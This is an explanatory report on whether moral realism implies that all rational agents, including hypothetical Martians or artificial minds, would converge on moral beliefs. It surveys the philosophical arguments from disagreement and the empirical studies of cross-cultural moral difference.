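# Does moral realism imply that all rational agents would come to agree?

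## What does moral realism claim, and what would it mean for rational agents to converge?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what any person or group thinks or feels about them. It is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are, whether they can be true and how anyone could know. A realist thinks it is a fact that slavery is unjust, and that slavery would still be unjust in a society where everyone approved of it.

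Many people, including philosophers, also think that if there are moral facts, agents who knew enough and reasoned well enough should end up agreeing about them. If the facts hold for everyone, that agreement should include people of other cultures, and perhaps aliens and artificial minds. This is a claim about what agents would come to believe, whereas realism is a claim about what is true, and people can easily move from one to the other without noticing.

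A single example is enough to distinguish moral realism from the claim that all rational agents would agree. Ruth, a human, thinks that causing pain for amusement is wrong. A Martian, whose species evolved with no connection to life on Earth, thinks there is nothing wrong with it. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Gilbert Harman describes asking his students whether it would be wrong for Martians to harm human beings if the Martians did not care about us and had no reason whatsoever to refrain. Realists and their opponents disagree about whether such creatures would have a reason to refrain, but Harman's description assumes they would not. Ruth's Martian simply holds the opposite opinion to hers, and the example leaves open what reasons he has.

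### What realists hold, and what their rivals hold

Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, breaks realism into three claims: moral judgments can be true or false (cognitivism), at least some of them are true, and their truth or falsity does not depend on human perceptions, attitudes or practices. On this view, "causing pain for amusement is wrong" is true or false regardless of Ruth's conviction or the Martian's indifference. If it is true, the Martian is mistaken, and he would still be mistaken if Ruth and every other human agreed with him.

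The third part, as Shafer-Landau puts it more exactly in the encyclopedia entry *Realism, Moral*, is that the truth of a moral claim does not depend on the attitudes people take toward *that claim*. Morality can still depend on minds in other ways. Pain is a mental state, and the wrongness of hurting someone surely has something to do with how it feels to them. The victim's feelings can matter a great deal, but what onlookers think about the rightness of the act can't settle whether it is right. A realist can also accept that circumstances matter, for example that cutting into someone's flesh is acceptable in surgery but not as a way of coercing them.

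The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* contrasts two facts about a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon even if we all believe otherwise, but if we all came to think it was worth more than its current $1,000, it would be. Realists think an act's wrongness is like the diamond's being made of carbon.

Definitions of moral realism vary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, while some accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought. The weaker definition is not much use for asking about agreement, because someone who thought that wrongness is simply whatever everyone would condemn on reflection could count as a realist under it. Truth and agreement would then go together by definition.

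Realism's main rivals each reject one of the three parts:

- Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts and always fail, much as an atheist thinks that people who describe God's wishes always fail.
- Expressivists think that Ruth is voicing an attitude against cruelty and not describing a feature of it, so she and the Martian clash in the way that two people with incompatible wishes clash.
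- Relativists think that an act is right or wrong only in relation to some moral framework, as a thing moves only in relation to some background, so Ruth can be right relative to her framework and the Martian relative to his.
- Constructivists think that there are moral truths but that they come from us, or from some idealised version of us, for instance from the plans people would settle on if they were fully informed and rational.

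These views are harder to separate than a list makes them look. Some expressivists call moral claims "true" but deny that anything independent of us makes them true. Someone who believes it is an objective fact that members of different castes have different duties is both a relativist and a realist. Relativism competes with realism only when it holds that a group's endorsement of a standard makes that standard correct for the group.

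Realists also claim less than people often assume. Enoch (2008) defends an uncompromising form of realism in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, but even he stresses that realism is only the existential thesis that there are *some* objective moral truths. A realist can therefore accept that some moral questions have no objective answer and that some values hold only locally. Someone can also be a realist without knowing what the moral truths are, and so without knowing whether Ruth or the Martian is right.

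### Four ways of claiming that agents would agree

Convergence means coming to hold the same moral beliefs. Philosophers can mean quite different things when they say that rational agents would converge. The meaning depends on four choices, each of which changes what we should expect to happen to Ruth and the Martian.

The most obvious choice is which agents are supposed to converge. Someone might expect all humans to agree eventually because they share a nature and a planet. The Martian could go on enjoying his sport forever without refuting that prediction. Bernard Williams, whom Hassan quotes, thought that ethical convergence might well happen "at least among human beings". A claim about all rational agents is much riskier because it covers every agent who could meet the standard, whether or not any such agent exists, so a single coherent Martian who never came to agree would refute it.

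In the claim that all rational agents would come to agree about morality, "rational" has to have a fairly thin meaning. An agent is rational in this sense if it is consistent, informed and good at reasoning, whatever its starting values. If an agent counted as rational only when it already had the right moral beliefs, the claim would be trivially true.

Claims about convergence also differ in the conditions they assume. One claim is that agents converge as they are, with all their ignorance and vanity. Ruth and the Martian plainly haven't, at least so far. A more cautious claim is that they would come to agree under favourable conditions, such as a common language, some years to talk and no quarrel over territory. The most cautious claim, and the one that matters most to philosophers, is that agents would agree under ideal conditions, which are full non-moral information, no reasoning errors,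 no bias and enough careful reflection.

Actual conditions are far from ideal. The Martian might believe that human screams are a greeting, own the arena, or never have thought about the matter for more than a minute. Each of these is a distorting factor, something that leads a judge away from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists the usual candidates as ignorance of non-moral facts, self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. If Ruth and the Martian would still disagree under ideal conditions, with all these factors removed, their disagreement is what the entry calls *radical*. Other writers use "fundamental", "deep" or "faultless" for roughly the same thing.

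It is hard to specify ideal conditions without deciding the dispute in advance or strongly biasing the result. Davis's *An Alternative to Relativism* excludes the truth of the disputed belief from the relevant considerations an ideal judge must be aware of, because including it would make radical disagreement impossible by definition. Davis's conditions are also stricter than most. The disputants must be free of cognitive shortcomings, and they must all know for certain that this is so, which stops Ruth from suspecting that the Martian has some flaw she hasn't spotted. Emotion is a harder problem. Many philosophers think it distorts judgment, while others think feelings can help us see what matters. Ruth might have to set aside her sympathy before her opinion counts on the first view, whereas the Martian might have to acquire some on the second.

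Anyone who claims that rational agents would converge must also specify whether they would come to share beliefs, desires or aims. If they share beliefs, the Martian will come to believe that causing pain for amusement is wrong, but he may still want to do it, just as someone convinced that eating meat is wrong may still order steak. If they share desires, he will stop wanting to do it, or at least want on balance to give it up. Michael Smith, another philosopher whom Hassan quotes, expects this stronger kind of agreement, "a convergence in our desires under conditions of full rationality". If they share aims, he and Ruth will work toward the same outcomes, such as closing the arenas. They could do this without sharing moral beliefs, since the Martian might want the arenas closed because they are bad for trade.

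Before we can expect even the beliefs of Ruth and the Martian to converge, the two must be asking the same question. In *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, Björnsson compares two people multiplying 936 by 724 with two people wondering whether a vending machine has anything tasty in it. If the first two arrive at the same answer, either both have succeeded or both have failed. The other two are each looking for something that suits their own palate, so one can say yes, the other no, and both can be right. Realists think that Ruth and the Martian resemble the pair doing arithmetic. Björnsson grants that they could, even if their disagreement never ends, since the topic might be difficult, but he sees little evidence that moral judgments in general work this way.

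Finally, predictions of convergence differ over whether the shared view has to be true. Someone who predicts only agreement would be right whether Ruth and the Martian both ended up condemning cruelty or both ended up relishing it. If the prediction is agreement on the truth, and causing pain for amusement is wrong, then the Martian has to change its mind. Williams had in mind a stronger kind of convergence, in which people agree because the view is true. He thought scientists might come to agree because they were guided by how things are, while agreement in ethics, even if it came, would have some other explanation. On this view, Ruth and the Martian could share an opinion, even a correct one, without its correctness having helped bring them together.

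### The entailment claim

This report uses "the entailment claim" for the view that if moral realism is true, then all rational agents would converge in their moral beliefs under ideal conditions. The claim covers non-human agents as well as humans, and it does not require them to share desires or aims. Strictly, it requires only that the agents agree, though those who accept it nearly always assume the agents would agree on the truth.

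On this view, either Ruth or the Martian is misinformed, muddled, biased or hasn't thought hard enough, or else moral realism is false, at least about causing pain for amusement. The view rules out the possibility that both have done everything an inquirer could do and still disagree, with one of them wrong.

Hassan states much the same idea in terms of disagreement, as the thesis that if there are fundamental moral disagreements, then realism is false. He names thirteen philosophers who have argued for it, including Williams, Smith and Derek Parfit, and they include both realists and opponents of realism. Realists who accept the thesis have to show that most moral disagreement would be resolved under better conditions, while opponents use it to argue against realism. Hassan sensibly adds that one remaining dispute, such as whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity, would not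 refute realism. Some of the claim's supporters argue that truth requires this sort of agreement, while McGrath (2010), in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, denies that realists are committed to more than trivial convergence claims.

### Agreement without moral truth, and moral truth without agreement

Whether or not those arguments succeed, realism and convergence are different claims, because we can describe situations where either one holds without the other.

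Suppose that nothing is right or wrong independently of anyone's attitudes. Suppose also that every species able to reason developed that ability by living in groups, and that living in groups leaves a deep revulsion at cruelty. The Martian has this revulsion too, though bad habits hide it until he reflects and drops them. He and Ruth learn where the revulsion came from, but they still feel it, just as sugar still tastes sweet to someone who learns why it does. Every rational agent in this world condemns causing pain for amusement, even under ideal conditions, yet moral realism is false there.

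Now suppose instead that causing pain for amusement really is wrong, independently of what anyone thinks, and that no mind can detect moral facts. Ruth believes it is wrong because her ancestors did better by disliking cruelty, and the Martian disagrees because its ancestors did better by enjoying it. Both know this and every other non-moral fact, and neither makes a mistake in reasoning. Ruth is right and the Martian is wrong, but neither could ever find that out. Ideal conditions don't help, because they give an inquirer all the non-moral facts but leave the moral ones to be worked out.

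The definition of realism does not rule out this second world. Hassan lists the possibility of moral knowledge as something most realists accept but none has to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism goes a bit further. It describes objective facts as "precisely those facts that we can all be mistaken about", so wanting moral facts to be objective is in tension with wanting a guarantee that we can find them. A defender of the entailment claim can reply that a moral truth hidden from every possible mind makes no sense, or that it would not count as morality. That may be right, but it would need an argument that draws on more than the three parts of realism.

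## Does persistent moral disagreement count against moral realism?

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus noticed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. If realism implies that all rational agents would agree under ideal conditions, one can argue that they wouldn't, so realism is false. But nobody has observed agents reasoning under ideal conditions, so most philosophers who argue from disagreement start with the disagreement we actually have, or could have. They argue that realists can't explain it, or that it leaves us unable to know the moral truths even if there are some.

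### Mackie's argument from relativity

Much of the modern debate goes back to J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie was an error theorist, and his "argument from relativity", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes and discusses in its entry on moral disagreement, goes roughly like this:

1. Moral codes vary between societies and periods, and between groups and classes within one society.
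2. This alone proves nothing, because scientists disagree too, and there are still facts about what they study.
3. Scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence. Moral codes differ because people live differently and come to approve of the way they live.
4. This explains the variation better than the idea that everyone perceives objective values and most people perceive them very badly.
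5. So there are probably no objective values.

Mackie's example is marriage. He thinks that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.

Suppose Mackie is right that people in monogamous societies approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, and suppose also that monogamy really is objectively better than the alternatives. Their approval would then happen to be correct. If there were no fact about which kind of marriage is better, they would approve of monogamy for the same reason. The "ways of life" explanation is therefore neutral on whether moral facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes the claim that the best explanation of moral variation rules out moral facts from the claim that it doesn't require them. Mackie's account supports only the second, which removes one possible reason for believing in moral facts but gives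 no reason against them.

Disagreement still poses a problem for realists, though. Enoch points out that a realist could grant that our moral opinions merely reflect our ways of life and still insist that there is a moral reality. But her own opinions would then merely reflect her way of life too, so she would have no idea what that reality is like.

### What realism predicts about agreement

Many ancient Greeks thought slavery was permissible, and we think it isn't. This doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter, since the Greeks may have been wrong. An argument from disagreement to anti-realism needs a further premise about how much agreement we should expect if there were moral facts. Realism doesn't imply one, since it is only a claim about what is true.

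Philosophers have suggested premises of very different strengths. If moral truths were self-evident, meaning that nobody who understood them could help believing them, then a single real disagreement would refute realism. Enoch thinks realists can and should deny that moral truths are self-evident in this way. David Wiggins offers a weaker premise: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." This premise is close to the entailment claim, and a critic who accepts it can argue that people in favourable circumstances still disagree more than they would if there were moral facts.

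Realists can make a weaker claim than Wiggins does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry finds little reason for them to claim more. They need only say that we can know *some* moral facts in favourable conditions. Disagreement among people who are ignorant or biased doesn't count against that claim. Philosophers disagree in better conditions, but mostly about very general theoretical questions, and a realist can admit that we may be unable to know the answers to those.

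Realists therefore have little reason to accept a premise about agreement that is strong enough to make realism easy to refute, and the weaker premises they would accept are compatible with most of the disagreement we see. Realists could even give up the idea that we can know moral facts, but few want to. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, calls realism without moral knowledge "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal".

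Some realists try to reduce the problem by saying the hardest disputes have no determinate answer. Enoch is suspicious of this. If it is indeterminate whether abortion is permissible, people who say it definitely is and people who say it definitely isn't are both mistaken, so the realist has two errors to explain instead of one.

### Is the absence of moral facts the best explanation?

An inference to the best explanation accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Philosophers often read Mackie's argument this way, but Brian Leiter's 2014 version fits better because it makes the absence of moral facts part of the explanation. According to Sampson's *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, Leiter draws on Nietzsche and argues from the failure of moral philosophers, over more than two thousand years, to agree on any foundational principle. They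 have not agreed, for example, on whether an act is right because of its consequences or because of the reasons for it. He explains this by saying that philosophers adopt the theories that satisfy their differing psychological needs, and that there are no moral facts to constrain their choice.

Leiter seems to assume that if there were moral facts, philosophers would gradually have come to agree about them. Derek Parfit was hopeful about future agreement but thought it was too early to expect it, because people have pursued moral reasoning free of religion for only a short time.

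Enoch gives several replies to arguments of this kind. He suggests that disagreement may not need much explaining, because people reason badly and agreement is the surprising thing, although he admits that treating all moral disagreement this way would be dogmatic. Some moral disagreement comes from disagreement about non-moral facts, but he doubts that this explains all of it, since nobody expects a lesson on the physiology of pain to change a Nazi's moral views. He puts more weight on ordinary sources of error, such as self-interest and a lack of sympathy, which would produce disagreement whether or not there were moral facts.

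His most important reply is that how good an explanation is depends partly on what we already have reason to believe. Someone with strong independent reasons for realism should find "there are no moral facts" an unlikely explanation of anything, while someone who thinks those reasons are weak should take it more seriously. Disagreement can therefore strengthen a case against realism, but it is a weak argument by itself.

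### Does disagreement show that we lack moral knowledge?

Other arguments leave open whether there are moral truths but challenge the idea that we know any. If they work for moral beliefs in general, they also weaken our reasons for thinking that there are moral truths.

The simplest of these is about peers, people who are as well placed as you are to get the answer right. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that you don't know something if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. She applied this to hotly disputed questions such as capital punishment and eating meat. Her principle fits well with conciliationism, the view that you should become less confident, or suspend judgment, when you find that a peer disagrees. The opposing view, steadfastness, is that you may often keep your belief.

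A sceptic can appeal to peer disagreement without assuming ideal conditions, because two people can be equally well placed to judge a question without being very well placed. The conclusion is therefore only that we lack knowledge now, not that we could never get it. It also doesn't apply to claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that pain is bad. McGrath doesn't count outliers as peers, so her conclusion covers only questions on which expert opinion is fairly evenly split. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Folke Tersman revised in March 2026, recent studies suggest that several of the debates she had in mind have clear majority positions.

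Staying confident when others disagree also seems more reasonable in ethics than in some other areas. Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, compare two cases. In one, you work out an 18% tip on a $45 bill as $8.10, and many of your friends get $8.20. You should clearly become less sure. In the other, you think homosexuality is morally permissible, and you know that a huge number of people, past and present, disagree. Most of us don't think you should become much less sure. An anti-realist can easily explain the difference by saying that your friends' answers are evidence that you've missed a fact about the tip, whereas there is no moral fact to miss.

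Fritz and McPherson grant the difference for the sake of argument but don't think it favours anti-realism. If a moral judgment were just a feeling, you could rationally stay steadfast, but you could also rationally become *more* confident on learning that most people disagree, which seems wrong. Once anti-realists allow for rational constraints on moral judgment, and for the thought that one might be mistaken, they lose this easy explanation of the difference. Another explanation is that steadfastness is sometimes morally important, but realists can accept this too.

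Another argument starts from luck. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief but doesn't know the time, because she could easily have been wrong. Epistemologists call a belief "safe" if the person couldn't easily have gone wrong using the same method. Some sceptics argue that moral beliefs are unsafe, because other people have used the same methods and reached the opposite conclusions. But it is hard to say what counts as the same method, and when a person could easily have believed something else.

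Risberg and Tersman (2019), in *A New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism*, think safety, as philosophers usually define it, is the wrong requirement. It concerns situations in which the facts are different but your belief is the same, whereas disagreement draws attention to situations in which the facts are the same but your belief is different. If you toss a coin to decide whether to believe a theorem, for example, the theorem can't change, but your belief could easily have been different.

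They also found a problem with arguments that combine conciliationism with radical disagreement. If conciliationism is true, people who keep disagreeing with a peer are ignoring evidence, so their conditions aren't ideal and their disagreement isn't radical. If conciliationism is false, both people may be justified in what they believe, so scepticism doesn't follow.

Risberg and Tersman's solution is to assume less. Their argument requires only that people under ideal conditions fail to agree, not that they keep disagreeing, and two people who both suspend judgment have failed to agree. To get from there to scepticism, Risberg and Tersman use a requirement they call adherence, adapted from Robert Nozick. Roughly, you know something only if you couldn't easily have failed to believe it, given that it is true and that you were at least as well placed to find out as you actually are. Your belief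 must also result from your being well placed, so someone whose wishful thinking would always lead her to believe a certain true theorem doesn't know it.

If two people are in the best conditions humans could hope for and only one arrives at the moral truth, those conditions evidently weren't enough to get a person there, so the one who succeeded was lucky. Worse conditions won't be enough either, so we can't know the answers to such disputes. Agreement doesn't automatically give us knowledge. Thomas Kelly imagines a tyrant who has killed all the dissenters on some question, and Risberg and Tersman reply that this doesn't turn the survivors' belief into knowledge, just as removing all the liquids nearby doesn't make a substance insoluble.

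A realist can resist the argument in two places. Risberg and Tersman argue only for what would follow if people still disagreed under ideal conditions, so a realist can deny that they would. Risberg and Tersman also count a person's skill at moral intuition, if there is such a skill, as part of how well placed she is to find the truth. A realist could say that the person who missed the truth had less of this skill, so the two were never equally well placed. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only human beings, and they don't think human disagreement could show that moral knowledge is impossible for every conceivable thinker.

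William Tolhurst's argument (1987) requires only that moral disagreement be possible. Two principles about justification together imply that if a person's belief is justified, nobody who is like them in every respect relevant to justification could believe the opposite. But for any moral belief a person holds, it seems a Martian could share all their non-moral beliefs and reason just as well, yet reject it. So, on this argument, no moral belief is justified, at least if moral beliefs are what realists think they are.

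One reply is permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one belief reasonable. Another is that Ruth, unlike the Martian, has a special ability to detect moral truths. Tolhurst thought this was the realist's best option but that it would "incur a significant theoretical debt", and he left open whether realists could settle that debt. A realist who accepts the entailment claim would instead have to deny that such a Martian could exist under ideal conditions. It is also unclear how giving up realism would help, since Tolhurst's premises don't mention realism.

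### Enoch's verdict

Enoch goes through every version of the argument from disagreement he knows of and concludes that those based on disagreement itself have "almost no weight" against realism. He thinks some are just confused. For example, it may be arrogant to tell people from another culture that they are wrong, but that is a reason to be polite rather than to think they are right.

Other arguments from disagreement raise real problems that aren't specific to disagreement. For example, realists have to explain how our moral beliefs could match facts that don't depend on us, which Enoch considers the most serious challenge to his own kind of realism. But this challenge would be just as serious if everyone agreed. Disagreement only rules out some possible answers, such as that moral truths are self-evident. Enoch gives the inference to the best explanation some force, but sees no reason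 to think realists can't answer it.

Enoch also rejects arguments that appeal to disagreements in which neither side has made a mistake in reasoning or lacks relevant evidence. Suppose Joan and John, both careful and sober, do the same long calculation and get different results. We conclude that one of them made a mistake, even if we can't find it, because we already think that such calculations have only one correct result. Enoch thinks a realist may treat a moral dispute in the same way and take the disagreement itself as evidence that someone has a cognitive shortcoming. Anyone who insists that neither side has one is assuming that realism is false.

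This works as a defence, but it is a poor basis for the entailment claim. If a false moral belief counts as a shortcoming in itself, the claim becomes trivial. If it doesn't, the realist is guessing that there is some other flaw, and she might be wrong. Enoch makes a similar point in a footnote and adds that if moral mistakes don't count as faults, faultless moral disagreement may be possible, but that there is no reason to think it would refute realism.

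Tersman is less dismissive in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. He finds problems in every argument from disagreement that he discusses, but thinks one that fails alone might still contribute to a larger case against realism.

### Do these arguments undermine themselves?

Philosophers disagree about free will, causation and numbers as persistently as they do about ethics. If persistent disagreement were enough to establish anti-realism, Shafer-Landau says, "the whole of philosophy must be demoted". Some people would accept this, but metaethics is also part of philosophy, so if there is no fact of the matter wherever capable people persistently disagree, there is no fact about whether moral realism is false. Enoch asks whether it is plausible that someone could reject gender equality without any cognitive shortcoming, but that nobody could reject the anti-realist's favourite argument without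 one.

Sampson makes the same kind of objection to the sceptical arguments. Many excellent epistemologists reject conciliationism, so by its own standards conciliationists should suspend judgment about it. David Christensen, a conciliationist, accepts this and says that conciliationists shouldn't be confident in their view. Adam Elga instead makes an exception for conciliationism itself, arguing that any method that could recommend abandoning itself would be incoherent. Christensen objects that this would require conciliationists to think they are either infallible about disagreement or incredibly lucky. Sampson argues that Elga's defence depends on claims other experts reject, so a conciliationist can't rationally rely on it.

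He also applies the objection to Justin Horn's 2016 argument about philosophers' best method, which is to adjust their intuitions and principles until they fit together. Horn argues that this method must be unreliable because it leads careful people to incompatible moral views. Epistemologists use the same method and disagree just as much, so Horn's argument would also undermine his own premises about justification.

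This helps realists only to a limited extent. Sampson claims to show that nobody can rationally accept the arguments' conclusions on the basis of those arguments, not that the arguments are unsound. As Christensen notes, conciliationism could be true even if our current evidence is against it. In that case, many of our moral beliefs would still be unjustified, though we wouldn't be in a position to believe that they were.

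Sceptics can also try to show that ethics differs from other subjects on which people disagree. Mackie, for example, said that scientists disagree for different reasons than moralists do, though such a difference is hard to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes another approach, in which sceptics admit that people disagree just as much elsewhere but combine moral disagreement with premises that hold only for ethics. For instance, natural selection may explain our moral beliefs in a way that gives us no reason to trust them, and this may not be true of our beliefs about what counts as good evidence.

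Risberg and Tersman say that requiring adherence for knowledge doesn't automatically lead to scepticism in other areas, because whether people's beliefs meet the requirement depends on how good their abilities are in each area. They leave open whether philosophers' beliefs about knowledge meet it. If they don't, nobody knows that knowledge requires adherence.

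## How much moral disagreement comes from distorting conditions?

Realists often answer arguments from disagreement by saying that most moral disagreement would disappear if people knew the facts, put their own interests aside and thought harder. Richard Boyd wrote in 1988 that agreement on non-moral questions "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral issues. Anti-realists expect much of it to remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement treats this dispute as essentially empirical, but notes that philosophers cite relatively few empirical studies when they discuss it.

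### Explaining disagreement away

Accusing an opponent of bias or irrationality can amount to no more than saying "you disagree with me". John Doris, Stephen Stich and their co-authors set a sensible standard in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*. Anyone who blames a moral view on irrationality needs evidence, apart from the view itself, that its holder has a cognitive impairment, and evidence that the impairment helps to produce the view. We can ask whether realists' other explanations for disagreement meet a similar standard.

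Some disagreements are only apparent, because people apply the same principle in different circumstances. Two societies might both believe that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances, yet only the one that faces regular famines allows infanticide. David Brink, a realist, suggests that rich and poor societies may treat their sick and elderly differently for a similar reason. We can test this suggestion without deciding who is right, by describing the same circumstances to members of both societies and seeing whether they still disagree.

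People also disagree about morality because they have different non-moral beliefs. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty may disagree only because they expect it to have different effects. Researchers can check for this by asking people factual questions, but it isn't always clear which questions are factual. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, lists whether a foetus is a person among the non-moral issues, though many people who ask that question are partly asking how we should treat it. The words "insult" and "challenge" also mix description with evaluation. Doris and his co-authors think this is more of a problem for realists, who can't attribute a disagreement to different factual beliefs unless they can separate facts from values.

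Self-interest may also distort moral judgment. Rich and poor people may disagree about taxes because each group favours the policy that benefits it, and someone who enjoys a practice has a motive to reject arguments that it is wrong. We can often identify a person's stake in a question without knowing the answer. But having a stake doesn't make someone wrong (enslaved people had a great deal to gain from abolition), and it doesn't show that the stake produced the belief. Two more informative tests are whether people would accept the same judgment if the roles were reversed, and whether people with nothing to gain also disagree.

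Prejudice is harder to identify neutrally. Suppose an employer thinks it is fine to pay foreigners less. If he believes foreigners are lazy and ignores evidence that they aren't, we can call him prejudiced without settling any moral question. If he has no false beliefs about foreigners but thinks they matter less, calling this a prejudice seems to assume that he is wrong.

In 1984, Parfit thought it was too early to expect moral agreement because religion had held back moral inquiry, as it had held back the study of nature before the scientific revolution. We can establish part of this without taking sides, since a society that punishes people for questioning its moral code is a bad place to find out whether the code is correct, whatever the code contains. But a believer who learns morality from scripture thinks that secular philosophers are the ones missing evidence. Whether she is right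 depends on whether God exists. That is arguably a non-moral question, but we can hardly expect researchers to settle it first.

Brink also stressed that moral disagreement can come from too little systematic reflection. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people often condemn an act, such as consensual incest between siblings, and stick to their verdict even when they can't give a reason for it. We could measure how much someone has reflected without judging their conclusions, but only if we knew what good reflection consists of, and philosophers describe it vaguely and disagree about it.

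### Brandt and the Hopi

The philosopher Richard Brandt did his own fieldwork to find out whether non-moral beliefs explain moral differences between cultures. In the best-known example from his 1954 study of the Hopi, a Native American people, children caught birds and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and adults didn't object. Brandt looked for a belief that might explain this, for instance that animals feel little pain, but didn't find one. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in some of their basic moral attitudes.

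Michele Moody-Adams objected in 1997 that every institution, utterance and action has a meaning peculiar to its own culture, so an outside observer can't be certain that people from two cultures are judging the same thing. She thought this difficulty "insuperable" for anyone who claims to have found an intractable disagreement between cultures. Doris and his co-authors answer that careful observation and interviews can tell us a lot, and that if she were right, realists couldn't appeal to the evidence either. Her criticism seems fair against any single observer's interpretation of a practice, which is a reason to look for studies that put the same case to everyone.

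### Honour in the American South

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen compared white Americans from the North and the South, who share a language and much else. They argued in 1996 that the South has a "culture of honor", in which a man must answer insults, with violence if necessary, to keep his reputation for strength. They traced it to settlers from herding regions of Britain. Livestock is easy to steal, so where the state was weak, herders protected themselves by being known for retaliating, and the culture continued after the herding ended.

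In Nisbett and Cohen's surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to say that violence would be "extremely justified" in response to various affronts. Nisbett and Cohen also sent hundreds of employers across the country a letter from a fictitious 27-year-old job applicant. In one version, he admitted killing a man in a fight after the man had boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he admitted stealing a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they analysed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones, but region made no difference to how employers treated the thief. One southerner wrote that "anyone could probably be in the situation you were in" and invited him to visit.

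They also ran an experiment on white male students at the University of Michigan. An assistant bumped into some of the students in a corridor and called each of them an "asshole", and the experimenters compared saliva samples from before and after. Among southerners, cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by about 85% after the insult, compared with about 40% in a control condition. Testosterone rose by about 14%, compared with 4%. The insult made almost no difference to the northerners' levels of either hormone.

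People's hormone levels don't establish their moral beliefs, since someone can be furious about an insult and still think it would be wrong to hit anyone. The surveys are the most direct evidence of moral disagreement here, followed by the letters.

Doris and Alexandra Plakias used this research in 2008 to argue that a good deal of moral disagreement would persist under ideal conditions. They and their colleagues go through the usual explanations and find that none fits well:

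- Northerners and southerners now live in similar economic conditions, so they don't seem to be applying the same values to different circumstances.
- They presumably agree on the facts, including that the applicant's rival humiliated him and that "asshole" is an insult.
- Being quick to fight doesn't obviously serve anyone's economic interests. Southern states have also written parts of the honour code into law, which suggests that southerners would apply it to everyone.
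- There is no independent evidence that southerners suffer from a cognitive impairment.

Doris and his co-authors admit that southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence the code causes, but think realists have to show that they would. They also argue that if two groups with so much in common wouldn't converge, we have little reason to expect groups that share much less to do so.

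Several critics doubt that northerners and southerners really disagree. Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, point out that both groups may think the violence is wrong and differ only in how strongly they disapprove of it or how ready they are to forgive it. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) instead objects to Nisbett and Cohen's account of honour as a deterrent. The first criticism seems important, since employers' sympathy for a man who regrets killing someone doesn't show that they think he was entitled to do it. The finding about "extremely justified" violence is harder to explain this way, but it too is partly a matter of degree.

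### Omissions, intentions and framing an innocent man

Fraser and Hauser prefer Hauser and Linda Abarbanell's 2010 study of the Maya in Chiapas, Mexico. Most Western respondents think causing a harm is worse than letting the same harm happen. So do Maya who live in towns, but the rural Maya in the study didn't judge the two differently. Doris and his co-authors still defend their reading of the research on honour, but they agree that this is a compelling example.

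Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) asked how much a person's intentions affect moral judgments, for example whether doing something by accident is less bad than doing it on purpose. They compared eight traditional small-scale societies with two Western ones, one urban and one rural. Intention made a large difference in both Western societies and some of the others, but little or none in other societies. This is striking because many philosophers would have guessed that everyone cares about intentions. The disagreement also seems to concern something basic about how people judge, so it is harder to explain away as the same principle applied to different circumstances. Still, a realist could suggest that people in some societies have practical reasons to ignore intentions, perhaps because intentions are hard to discover, and that they might revise their judgments if they thought about cases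 where the intention is certain.

Doris and his colleagues also cite unpublished data on a famous thought experiment. After a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence, a mob will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish someone at once. The authorities can't find the murderer, so they frame an innocent man. American undergraduates of European descent tended to say this was wrong, whereas Chinese undergraduates tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

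The researchers asked both groups whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and found no significant differences. Doris and Plakias add that partiality is also an unlikely explanation, because nobody has a personal stake in a hypothetical case. This is closer to a proper test than the research on honour, because the researchers gave everyone the same case and checked at least some of their factual beliefs. But the data are unpublished, so others can't easily assess them, and undergraduates aren't representative of any country's population.

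Fitzpatrick thinks the results also show some agreement. The Chinese students blamed the mob for what happened to the innocent man, so they seem to have cared about the wrong done to him. Both groups may value individual liberty and social harmony but weigh them differently. Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, goes further, arguing that responses to the case reflect cognitive defects, such as partiality, that ideal agents wouldn't have. He also argues that realists should expect cultures to disagree about such cases, because individuals and groups are at different points in their moral development and rely on different moral models. The charge of partiality has to meet the standard that Doris and his co-authors set for irrationality, so it needs evidence other than the students' answers.

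### Have these people reflected enough?

Fitzpatrick's main objection applies to all these studies. Realists who expect agreement expect it from people who use a good method of moral inquiry. For many of these realists, that method is *reflective equilibrium*, the mutual adjustment of intuitions and principles that Horn thought unreliable. You start only with judgments you are fairly confident about when you are calm and have no stake in the matter. When a judgment conflicts with a principle, you revise whichever you are less committed to. In the "wide" version, you also compare your moral views with rival moral theories and make them fit with your other beliefs, including those about science and philosophy. You stop when everything fits together, which may never happen.

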